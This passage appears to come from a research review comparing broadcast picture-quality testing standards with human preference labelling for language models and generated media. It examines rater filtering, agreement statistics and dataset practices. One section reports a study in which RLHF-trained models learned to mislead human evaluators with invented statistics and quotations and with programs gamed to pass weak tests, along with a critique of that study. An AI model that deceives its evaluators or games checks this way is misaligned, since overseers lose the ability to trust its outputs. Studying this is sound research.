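The reactor prompts may not have been equivalent, since the panel rated one of them 15 points higher. A pair of prompts about reverse-engineering an app is better evidence, because the panel's averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3) even though 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Averaging therefore seems to work well when raters waver, but it is most misleading when they hold firm and opposite views.

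### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points.

They got the first figure by drawing five raters at a time and calling a prompt harmful or harmless by majority vote, with 50 as the threshold. They did this with all the raters, with only the more consistent half, and with only the less consistent half. Compared with using everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts with the more consistent half and on 11 with the less consistent half. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent raters flipped only the 17, or about 11%. Some of those flips could come from chance, because removing any half of the panel could change the verdict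 on a borderline prompt.

The two halves' average ratings differ by 13.2 points, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. That is still a substantial shift. The more consistent raters saw more harm, and across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

Whether this is noise depends on what the measure of inconsistency detects. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They didn't use repeated items. They divided that variance by the variance expected in random groups of the same person's scores, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

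Two invented raters show the problem:

| Prompt | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, mild | 90 | 20 |
| Weapons, severe | 90 | 90 |
| Fraud, mild | 20 | 20 |
| Fraud, severe | 20 | 90 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0 | 1.5 |

Rater 1 judges by topic and rater 2 by severity. Both follow a clear rule, but rater 2 scores as unreliable on this measure. With more prompts per theme, rater 2's ratio would fall towards 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A filter based on this measure could therefore remove the raters who distinguish a safety question about weapons from a request to build a weapon.

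The filter does not seem to target a demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But background does have some effect on the harm ratings themselves. Li, Mire and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower scores, and raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. These and other personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

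So the filter probably removes some noise, but it also removes people with a more lenient view of harm, and we can't tell the two apart from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the filter improves a reward model. A safer filter would remove only raters who contradict themselves on identical items, as Jindal and colleagues did with computer graphics. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

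One objection is that developers could account for inconsistency with a richer statistical model, such as one with a reliability term for each rater. But the term *k* in the extended Bradley–Terry formula would be low both for a rater with no opinion and for one with a firm minority view. Repeated items would distinguish the two, but would not reveal a rater who consistently misreads "helpful". To find that rater, the developer would have to ask people what they thought the question meant, or check whether groups of raters interpret it differently.

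Any average also depends on who is on the panel. The ITU asks laboratories to report their viewers' characteristics, such as age, gender and occupation, because there is evidence that panels with different skill levels produce different results. The same information about annotators would help users of a preference dataset judge whose tastes a model has learned.

### Errors that a panel cannot see

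A mistake in a proof or a drug dose matters whether or not anyone notices it, unlike a fault in a picture. Adding raters can also make the panel's verdict worse. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of picking the correct one of two answers, the majority of a three-person panel will be right 35% of the time, and the majority of a 15-person panel only 21%. Screening out raters for disagreeing with the panel would then penalise those who spotted the mistake.

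Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to check each answer against the story. In the other task, ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

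Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they imitated a hurried tester by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This is how often people approved wrong outputs:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
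|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first reading experiment, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly more time than before on the programs, so they had not become lazier. The trained models had learned to invent statistics and quotations and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the students wrote.

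*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) showed that the original study's training had serious flaws. The reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given a version of the story cut so short that about 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable, so it could still learn to persuade but had little chance of learning to be correct. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut off.

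Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full stories. Wen's team told them that it had cut the stories deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in deciding which argument was right.

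The rerun covers one of the three experiments and did not involve human raters. It also doesn't affect the figures in the "before" column, where people approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before RLHF could make them more persuasive. The "after" column shows what can happen when a model is trained to win approval from a judge who lacks the facts. It is weak evidence about how often RLHF misleads people when the model and its judge have enough information, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

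### Expert viewers and measured tasks

BT.500 has two methods that depend less on ordinary viewers' opinions. In the expert viewing protocol, at least nine specialists in the relevant kind of video processing watch the original and then two processed versions in random order. They grade both versions from 10 (imperceptible impairment) to 0 (severely annoying everywhere). Most levels of severity have two grades, the higher for faults in part of the picture and the lower for faults everywhere. Sessions last up to 20 minutes and can be held in a quiet office, and the experts need not take an eyesight test.

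ITU offers this protocol to laboratories that lack the time or money for a formal test, and says the results are only a preliminary indication. It tried the protocol at a meeting of MPEG, a group that develops video coding standards, with 30 experts watching high-definition clips and 32 watching ultra-high-definition clips. Rankings from 9, 12, 15 and 18 experts were very similar, although some conditions changed rank when only 9 or 12 voted. The trial shows that nine experts can replace 18. It included no ordinary viewers, so it cannot show whether the public would rank the codecs as experts do.

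A video expert spots faults quickly, but ordinary viewers still decide whether those faults matter. In AI training, when a doctor checks a medical answer, the doctor's verdict should overrule the public's. A developer who copies the expert viewing protocol for medical answers would therefore have to treat the public's vote as the rough guide and the expert's as final, which reverses the protocol's ranking.

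Even experts need enough time to judge reliably. The students in the programming experiment knew Python well but still approved many wrong programs within their ten minutes. The official answers to the reading questions came from another panel, whose three to five members worked without a time limit. Developers who pay experts by the label may be encouraging them to skip the checking that makes their labels valuable.

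Performance methods give viewers a task instead of asking for their opinion. ITU suggests having viewers find information, read text or identify objects on the screen, and measuring picture quality by their speed or accuracy. An experimenter can also prepare two pictures, put a known fault in one, and see whether viewers can tell which one has the fault.

The most direct counterpart in AI training is an answer that a computer can check, such as a program with tests or a sum with a known result. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But the check has to be thorough. The programming problems had 34 tests on average, and when the reward depended on only the two easiest, the models wrote programs that looked right to the students but failed the other tests.

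For explanations and summaries, a developer could stay closer to the television method and test what readers understood. One group reads summary A, another reads summary B, and both groups answer the same questions about the original document. If A's readers get more answers right, A conveyed more, even if people say they prefer B. This takes more work than collecting votes, so it suits comparisons between finished models better than labelling thousands of training pairs.

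Many responses need to be judged on both accuracy and clarity. A doctor with time to check can say whether a recommended dose is right, while patients can say whether the explanation is clear. If the developer pools everyone's overall preferences, the patients' preference for a clearer explanation could outweigh the doctor's judgement of the dose. It would be safer to have the doctor remove the wrong answers first and then ask patients to choose among the rest.

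## How are AI-generated images, video and speech being rated?

Raters can judge much of what matters in a generated picture or voice by looking or listening, so broadcast methods should suit these media better than text. The main obstacle is again that there is no original to compare with. *Quality Prediction of AI Generated Images and Videos* (2024) notes that most automatic quality models measure how closely a picture reproduces a pristine reference, and that their designers did not have generated faults in mind. A picture with no blur or noise can still show a person with three arms. Researchers are therefore collecting new human scores to train better quality models, and some say they followed BT.500.

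### What the datasets borrow from BT.500

For *AGHI-QA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected scores for 4,000 generated pictures of people. They gave the same 400 prompts to ten image generators, much as a codec test runs the same clips through every codec. They also added "a real photo of" to each prompt to rule out cartoons, which gave the raters a common standard.

For *CAS-IQA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built CAS-3K, a dataset of 3,565 synthetic angiograms, which are X-ray images of blood vessels. A real angiogram requires injecting a contrast agent that can cause allergic reactions and kidney problems. Generating the same image from a plain X-ray might spare patients the injection.

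*AGAV-Rater* (Cao, Min and colleagues, 2025) used eight programs to add sound to 386 AI-generated videos. The resulting 3,088 clips form the rated part of the dataset, AGAVQA-3k.

| | Raters | Scale | Training | Sessions | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT.500 | At least 15 for most methods | Depends on the method | Instructions and practice clips | Up to about half an hour | Kurtosis, correlation or iterative method |
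| AGHI-QA | 23 | Two sliders, 0 to 5 | Instructions | About an hour, with 10 minutes' rest every 30 | Part of the kurtosis rule; nobody removed |
| AGAVQA-3k | 15 | Three bars, 1 to 5 | Instructions and 24 clips | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |
| CAS-3K | 3 | Three scores, 0 to 100 | Guidelines and 200 practice images | Breaks suggested every 30 minutes | BT.500's outlier rule; nobody removed |

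AGHI-QA comes closest to the standard. Its raters had normal or corrected vision, worked in a simulated living room and saw the pictures in random groups. But they worked fast, in ten sessions of about an hour each. Anyone who rated all 4,000 pictures had at most about nine seconds to look at each one, read its prompt and move two sliders, whereas a typical single-stimulus trial under BT.500 takes 23 seconds.

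Li, Wu and colleagues also left out half of the kurtosis rule. They would have removed any rater with more than 5% outliers, whereas BT.500 removes such a rater only if the outliers fall on both sides of the mean. This didn't affect their results, since nobody exceeded 5%. But anyone who copies the rule from their paper could remove raters who simply give higher scores than others.

CAS-3K departs much further from BT.500. Wang and colleagues cite the standard as the basis for recruiting three graduate students in biomedical engineering, although even its expert viewing protocol needs nine people. They also report that BT.500's procedure found no outliers, but it can't find any among three ratings, even if one student clicks at random throughout. With three ratings, no score can be more than 2/√3, or 1.15, standard deviations from the mean, and the procedure's lower threshold is 2. Its higher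 threshold of 4.47 would actually apply, because the kurtosis of three ratings is always 1.5 unless they are all equal.

Their check before the test was more useful. The students practised on 200 images and could start the test only once their scores correlated with one another above 0.7. This shows that the students agreed with each other, but a radiologist might have scored the images differently. Two radiologists helped to define the three criteria, but the students did the scoring.

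Three raters per picture can be a sensible choice for training data, for the same reason that one label per pair can be, but citing BT.500 for it is a problem. The 2023 edition of P.910 would have been a better model, because it includes a protocol for a few raters who repeat their ratings. The students scored each picture only once on each criterion.

CAS-3K has a reference, which most generated media lack. The students saw the plain X-ray and a real angiogram of the same patient next to the synthetic one. The heart had moved between the two X-rays, so the vessels did not line up exactly, and raters had to overlook a small shift but not a missing branch. Sony researchers presented an automatic method for a similar problem in December 2025, according to Gutiérrez and Brunnström, who report on VQEG's meetings. It judges computer-generated views against references that do not line up with them.

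Cao and colleagues don't mention BT.500 in the main description of their experiment, but they give better evidence of reliability than the other two teams. They repeatedly split their 15 raters at random into two groups, whose average scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.83. If two half-panels correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that two full panels would correlate at 2r/(1 + r), which is about 0.9 here, slightly below the agreement between the ten environments that Pinson and colleagues tested.

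A second part of AGAVQA-3k, 75 questions that ask which of several soundtracks best fits a video, rests on weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues took the clips and correct answers from the demonstration pages of eight sound-generation methods, and checked the answers themselves. They call this material objective because it came from third parties. But the correct answer on each page is the soundtrack from the method the page promotes, and that method's developers probably chose examples on which it did well.

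Under BT.500, every test report should include the "fullest descriptions possible" of the raters, materials and methods. A report that only cites BT.500 leaves readers to guess which of the standard's rules the team followed.

### Scores that always average 50

All three teams converted their raters' scores before averaging them. For each rater, Li, Wu and colleagues calculated

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

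and then rescaled the result as 100 × (z + 3) / 6. If a rater's scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a picture that gets 4.6 has a z of 2 and a final score of 83. This removes differences in strictness, and also differences in how much of the scale each rater uses, which subtracting a rater's bias would leave in place.

The conversion also removes all information about the pictures' overall quality, because a rater's average picture always gets 50. If next year's generators made every picture score a full point higher, the rater's mean would rise to 4.0, but the average picture would still get 50. A developer therefore can't use these scores to track progress between datasets, or read a 50 as "fair". Including the same anchor pictures in both tests would make a comparison possible if the researchers published the raw scores.

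The conversion may undermine one of AGHI-QA's findings. Li, Wu and colleagues report that images scored higher overall for matching the prompt than for perceptual quality, and conclude that generators are better at following prompts than at drawing plausible people. If they converted the two sets of scores separately, both sets must average about 50, regardless of the ratings. The comparison makes sense only if they pooled the sets first, and their formula doesn't show whether they did. Comparisons between generators on the same question don't have this problem.

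### Why one question about quality is not enough

A viewer grading a compressed football match knows what the picture should look like, so "How good is the quality?" has a fairly clear meaning. The question is less clear for AI-generated video. Given the prompt "a cat dancing on ice", one generator might produce a sharp video of a dog, another a cat whose legs pass through each other, and a third a blurred but otherwise correct video. A panel might give all three the same score, although each has a different fault.

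VQEG now has a project on generated content, known as SOGAI. VQEG's *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)* says that a request to rate a video's quality must expand into questions about such things as prompt consistency, plausibility, style, lip-sync and translation. These questions also require different information:

| Question | What the rater needs |
|---|---|
| Is the picture or sound clear? | The output alone |
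| Could this scene exist? | The output and ordinary knowledge of the world |
| Does the movement look natural? | The video at full speed |
| Does it match the prompt? | The output and the prompt |
| Do the lips match the speech? | The video with its sound |
| Is the dubbed translation accurate? | Both versions, and a knowledge of both languages |

The order of the questions probably affects the ratings. AGHI-QA's raters saw the prompt while they judged perceptual quality, so they may have given lower quality scores to images that didn't match it. Researchers could avoid this by asking about quality before they reveal the prompt.

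The top-rated generator can depend on which question raters are asked. In AGHI-QA, Playground v2.5 had the highest perceptual quality of the open generators, while CosmicMan, which its developers had tuned on photographs of people, matched prompts best. In AGAVQA-3k, the SVA method had the best audio quality, but ElevenLabs had the best match between sound and picture and the best overall score. A developer who saw only the overall scores would not learn that SVA produced better audio.

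Asking two questions doesn't always separate the qualities being rated. AGHI-QA's "perceptual quality" still combines natural anatomy, technical distortion and beauty, so a beautiful picture with a malformed hand can score the same as a dull one without faults. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (Lerch, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with generated music. An inexperienced listener asked about "quality" may confuse how good the piece is with how good the recording is. Distortion may also be deliberate, as in many synthesised sounds, so a listener can't always tell a fault from an artistic choice.

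Raters for large preference datasets usually answer only one question. Pick-a-Pic, for example, has 500,000 images and records people's overall choices between them. Li, Wu and colleagues tested PickScore, a model trained on those choices, on AGHI-QA, their set of pictures of people. PickScore's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the panel's scores for perceptual quality and 0.49 with its scores for matching the prompt. We would expect such similar correlations if people's overall choices mix the two. Models trained on AGHI-QA's quality scores reached 0.73 to 0.84, though they had the advantage of learning from the same panel.

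AGHI-QA also has much narrower labels. Three people marked which of six body parts were visible in each picture and which were distorted. Li, Wu and colleagues then gave the same task to five general-purpose vision-language models, and four of them scored only 10% to 14% on whether hands were distorted. A model that called every hand normal would score about 10% if the labellers marked about 90% of hands as distorted.

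If so, the label is a poor guide to which pictures people would mind. A slightly long finger and a hand with no thumb both count as distorted. BT.500's impairment scale would separate faults that are "perceptible but not annoying" from those that are "very annoying". Raters normally need an original to compare against when they use that scale, but they could probably judge anatomy without one because everyone knows what a hand looks like.

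### Pass-or-fail labels for video reward models

Developers who train a video generator on human preferences usually show raters two videos made from the same prompt. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this produces unreliable labels, because the two videos are often about equally good and the rater has to invent a reason to choose. Allowing ties helps only partly, since raters differ in how close two videos must be to count as tied. With five-grade ratings, raters similarly differ on where one grade ends and the next begins. In one trial for an earlier dataset, VideoScore, agreement between raters was barely above chance.

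Lian and colleagues instead had raters watch one video at a time and pass or fail it on whether it was physically plausible, showed its subjects without deformities or matched the prompt. They collected labels for 250,000 training videos and another 50,000 test videos from other generators.

To check the method, five raters labelled some videos in both ways. They agreed 77% of the time on pass or fail and 55% of the time on comparisons. These percentages exaggerate the advantage of pass or fail, because two people guessing between two options will match at least half the time. Agreement in this sample was still higher for pass or fail after correcting for chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49 against 0.35 for comparisons (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

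This is the opposite of the result for Chinese paintings, where experts agreed more when they compared. But the experts were comparing matters of taste, such as composition, across paintings that varied in quality. The video raters were looking for a definite fault, and both videos in each pair were generated from the same prompt.

A reward model needs pairs, so Lian and colleagues made them afterwards by matching any video that passed with any that failed, even if the prompts were different. This makes good use of the labels but loses the control for content that same-prompt pairs provide. In an invented example, half of the videos show a calm lake and pass 90% of the time, while the other half show gymnasts and pass 20% of the time. In 73% of the pairs, the video that passed shows a lake and the one that failed shows a gymnast. A reward model that always preferred lakes to gymnasts, and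 chose at random when both videos had the same subject, would be right about 85% of the time. It would be useless in training, where the reward model has to pick the best of several videos generated from the same prompt.

Lian and colleagues report that mixed-prompt pairs worked about as well as same-prompt pairs, so the shortcut may not have done much harm. Their method also uses videos from prompts that produced only one video. Reporting the reward model's accuracy separately for same-prompt pairs would settle whether the shortcut did much harm.

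Lian and colleagues treat two videos that both passed as a tie, with the same half-and-half penalty that suits tied text responses, but they don't treat two failures as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. VideoAlign, an earlier video reward model trained on comparisons, includes both kinds of tie. Adding ties between passes barely changed the reward model's accuracy (77.6% without them, 78.3% with them). But a generator trained with the tie-based reward model scored 0.90 on an automatic test of how realistic people look, against 0.87 without ties. Lian and colleagues think the ties stop the reward model from giving extreme scores to a few good videos, which the generator would then learn to imitate.

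On videos from other generators, their reward model was right about plausibility and deformity 80% of the time, compared with 72% for VideoAlign. But the test labels were pass/fail, like the training labels, and Bansal and colleagues found signs that a test favours models trained on the same kind of label. The main results for the trained generators come from automatic scores and selected examples. A blind test with a panel would show whether viewers can see the improvement.

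### Voices that sound nearly human

The best synthetic speech systems score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to tell them apart, the opposite of the problem with video. Suppose two voices have true scores of 4.5 and 4.6. A typical standard deviation near 4.5 is 0.66, so an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 680 ratings of each voice. The stretching of the scale that Cooper and Yamagishi measured might reduce that number, but would also make the scores hard to compare with older ones.

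An experimenter could test directly whether a synthetic voice passes for a person's, which even a precise score would not show. Listeners would hear a recording of a person and a synthetic version of the same sentence, in random order, and say which is the person. If they are right half the time, they can't tell the two apart on those sentences. With 400 independent judgements, the 95% interval for the share of correct answers would be about ±5 percentage points. The test would be a speech version of BT.500's performance methods.

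A synthetic voice can also sound natural while misreading the script. If a synthetic newsreader says "fifty" where the script says "fifteen", a listener without the script has no reason to lower the score. Listeners need the script to judge accuracy, just as viewers need the prompt to judge whether a picture matches it. They don't need the script to judge whether the voice sounds natural, and reading it first might make them miss a slurred word. ITU has long treated intelligibility separately, and at its June 2026 meeting it approved a correction to P.807, the standard for testing intelligibility.

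ITU is also preparing a standard for AI-generated speech. ITU's *Quality of speech generated with machine learning techniques* (2025) describes a plan to identify audible differences in such speech and define methods for testing it. The plan covers speech synthesis, compression, noise removal and spoken chatbots. Orange, Alibaba and the Technical University of Berlin support the work, which ITU expects to finish in 2027.

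### How far the new standards have got

SOGAI aims to standardise both human tests and automatic measures for generated media. It covers video made from prompts, automatic dubbing and the transfer of a visual style from one video to another. It first met in May 2025 at Meta's headquarters. According to Gutiérrez and Brunnström, Meta engineers gave two of the four talks, on how they test dubbing and the enlargement of low-resolution video. The other two were about how people use five-grade scales and about a dataset of AI-generated 360-degree images.

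At the December 2025 meeting, both SOGAI talks were about compression with neural networks, which is an easier problem because a compressed picture still has an original to compare it with. One speaker, Benjamin Herb, reported that automatic measures were about as reliable for neural codecs as for conventional ones. IENT's *Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) Meeting in Krakow, Poland* (2026) lists SOGAI among the projects discussed that May. So far the project's page has minutes and a literature review, but no test method. VQEG will hold its next meeting online from 14 to 18 December 2026.

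Nothing public suggests that the July 2026 edition of P.910 fills the gap. ITU has released the text only to registered users. The public summary does not mention generated content, and neither do the headings in the 2023 edition.

Lerch and colleagues conclude that researchers evaluate generated music so inconsistently that comparing results across studies is "essentially impossible". The image and video datasets are becoming similarly hard to compare. Their scales include 0 to 5, 1 to 5, 0 to 100 and pass or fail, and "quality" covers different things in each dataset.

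MPEG is considering adding AI-generated video to one of its test datasets. In September 2026, China submitted a *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video* (2026) to an ITU working party on the broadcasting side, where BT.500 belongs. It is an information document, which the working party can discuss but which does not change the standard.

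## Which of these practices do language-model pipelines follow?

Preference labelling for text has no established standard like BT.500, so each developer has set its own rules. Some have published enough about their raters to show which broadcast practices they follow.

### Six labelling pipelines

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. A contractor saw four to nine responses to a prompt, scored each from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs for far less work than 36 separate comparisons. But the pairs are not independent, since a contractor who misreads the prompt may get many of them wrong. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs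 together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted.

Anthropic had crowdworkers hold live conversations with its models, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. At each turn they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. When Anthropic reviewed its crowdworkers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data.

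Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023). Each rater wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta collected helpfulness and safety labels separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process in which raters could also edit the response they preferred. The edited version ranked above both originals.

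PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting themselves, was designed instead to record how people differ. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) therefore gave its 1,500 participants no definition of a good response. Participants rated up to four responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that people would not try to match their earlier scores.

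Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected labels on 40,476 pairs for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a more recent dataset from the chip company Nvidia. More than 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them judged each pair.

The sixth pipeline is Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard. Anyone can vote, so there is no selection test or training.

In the table, "not reported" means only that the main account of the labelling does not mention a practice. The team may still have followed it.

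| Pipeline | Labels per item | Scale and ties | Rater selection | Guidelines or training | Session limits | Order balancing | Anchors or repeated items | Post-screening | Published agreement | Individual ratings with rater identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly 1 | Ranking; ties done | Done | Done | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 72.6% | Not done |
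| Anthropic | 1 | Choice with strength; ties not done | Done | Brief instructions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not done on labels | About 63% | Not done |
| Llama 2 | Not reported | Choice with strength; ties not done | Done | Done | Not reported | Not reported for training labels | Not reported | Not reported | 0.37–0.55 (AC2), separate test | Not done |
| PRISM | 1 | Hidden slider; ties possible | Done, by country and background | Not done, by choice | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Done |
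| HelpSteer3 | 3 to 5 | Six grades; ties not done | Done | Done | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Done, on labels | 0.89 (weighted kappa) | Not reported |
| Chatbot Arena | Mostly 1 | Choice; ties done | Not done | Not done | Not reported | Done | Not reported | Proposed | 72% to 83% | Done for some votes |

### What the agreement figures compare

The percentages in the table measure different kinds of agreement, so they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's trained contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. Chatbot Arena's developers reported in 2024 that its visitors agreed 72% to 83% of the time with experts who had checked the answers.

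A dataset can score well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. If raters all preferred the longer response, they would always agree with each other but would often disagree with a researcher who judged only quality.

Whether agreement with researchers matters depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT's raters as an extension of its designers, because OpenAI screened them partly for agreement with its own rankings. On that view, a low agreement score is a failure. PRISM's participants were there to give their own opinions, so a researcher who disagreed would have no grounds for calling them wrong.

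OpenAI also hired a second group of raters, who did not take the screening test and produced no training data, to see whether they also liked InstructGPT. Surprisingly, they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group. The screening was partly meant to find people who noticed sensitive content, so it may not have been the kind of test that raises agreement. Still, the figures are no evidence that it made raters more consistent.

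Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. Meta's figure comes from a separate evaluation in which three people compared Llama 2 with other chatbots on a seven-point scale. The figure is a Gwet's AC2 score, which corrects for chance agreement and counts near misses as partial agreement. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were towards the lower end when the two models had similar win rates and towards the upper end when one was clearly better. These scores are weak evidence of how well raters agreed on the 1.4 million training labels, which came from comparisons between two versions of Llama 2.

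Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5% about which was safer, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. To give an overall preference, a rater has to weigh safety against helpfulness, and people do this differently. Meta's separate labels avoid that problem, but the developer then has to weigh the two.

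HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.89 is the highest figure in the table but the least informative, because Nvidia kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most. If five people rated a pair +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where a positive number favours the second response, Nvidia would keep +2, +2 and +1. Those ratings look almost unanimous, although two of the five people preferred the first response.

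Nvidia also removed pairs whose three remaining ratings were more than two points apart, but this filter can't remove a pair that five people rated. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five must favour the same response by 1, 2 or 3 points, which puts their ratings at most two points apart.

Even random clicking would therefore produce a high kappa. Quadratic-weighted kappa compares the squared differences between ratings of the same pair with those expected by chance:

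κ = 1 − (average squared difference within a pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

If five people chose at random among the six grades, the three closest ratings would have an average squared difference of about 1.03. The difference expected by chance in the kappa formula would be about 9.1, so kappa would be 1 − 1.03/9.1, or 0.89, the same as Nvidia's published figure. With only three random raters per pair, kappa would still be 0.83, although the second filter would discard 72% of the pairs.

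Nvidia's raters were clearly not clicking at random, since reward models trained on their labels did well on separate benchmarks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues themselves credit the filtering for part of the high kappa. To judge how much of it comes from the raters, a reader would need either the kappa before filtering or the share of pairs that the filter removed.

### Selection tests and guidelines

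Of these practices, text pipelines have taken the selection of labelers furthest. OpenAI tested candidates on ranking responses, spotting sensitive content and writing careful answers to difficult prompts. On the first two, it used a flexible pass mark of 75% agreement with its researchers. Meta used four tests, including a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. In another, candidates had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of 31 questions.

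Meta's tests probably applied to the people who supplied preference labels. Two of the four tests included ranking answers, and Meta describes the process as selecting people for its "different data collection tasks". *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, doubts that the tests applied to these people, because the tests seem to concern written example answers.

The ITU keeps a system's developers off the panel that rates it, but OpenAI and Meta chose outsiders who agreed with the developers. Selecting for agreement makes sense if the raters are applying a policy, such as what counts as dangerous advice. For matters of taste, it makes the panel a less independent check on the developer.

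Anthropic checked samples of crowdworkers' writing instead of their choices, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. The 63% agreement gives that guess little support, though letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant may also have lowered agreement.

Several newer projects test raters on the labelling itself. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, required every rater to complete a calibration phase, and only those who agreed often enough with expert labels could go on to real work. Prompts on controversial or toxic topics went only to staff with extra training. This is sensible for safety, but any difference between their labels and other raters' labels could come from the topics or the people.

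Meta researchers and their partners went further with the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces. They organised raters into groups of 500 who shared a country and language. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and a group could move on only once it had passed at least 85% of them. A group could meet that target even if 75 of its members failed every test, so the team also checked individuals and removed more than 350. Auditors also graded the reasons raters gave for their choices as high, medium or low quality.

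Written guidelines are nearly as common as selection tests, and some, like HelpSteer3's, define the preference labels numerically. Raters first score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the guidelines tie the strength of the preference to the difference between those scores. A difference of up to 1 means "slightly better", 1 to 2 means "better", and 2 or more means "much better". These definitions are a kind of written anchor, since they give the words a meaning that does not depend on the other pairs in the session. However, the ranges overlap, so a difference of exactly 1 could be "slightly better" or "better".

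The guidelines also tell raters that length should not affect their choice, except when two responses are otherwise equal. Raters cannot declare a tie, so some ties may enter the dataset as preferences about length. If those preferences conflict, they can average to zero, and Nvidia leaves pairs with an average of zero out of training. But the reward model will learn to prefer longer answers if most raters do.

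Rater selection and guidelines are popular partly because they cost little per label. A one-hour test costs the same whether the rater goes on to label 100 pairs or 10,000, while repeated items and extra labels add to the cost of every batch.

### Why anchors and repeated items are rare

OpenAI says that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons". Anthropic's fuller explanation is that it hoped a large, varied dataset, with errors averaging out across the crowd, would be worth about as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one. That is a reasonable approach for training data, but it doesn't explain why there were no anchors, since a few hundred fixed pairs would add very little to the cost of 1.4 million comparisons.

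Speed may be part of the reason. Meta collected labels in weekly batches because its reward model became less accurate as the chatbot improved and produced unfamiliar responses. Anthropic also updated its models about once a week in the last stage of its project. A team on that schedule has a more obvious use for new pairs than for old ones.

The design of the task also makes it harder to have several raters judge the same pair. In four of the six pipelines, raters write their own prompts, so nobody else sees the same pair unless the developer saves it and sends it out again. The repeated items in PRISM that Ghafouri and colleagues studied exist only because some participants happened to write the same prompt and receive the same response more than once.

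Yet developers have run into questions that anchors would have helped to answer:

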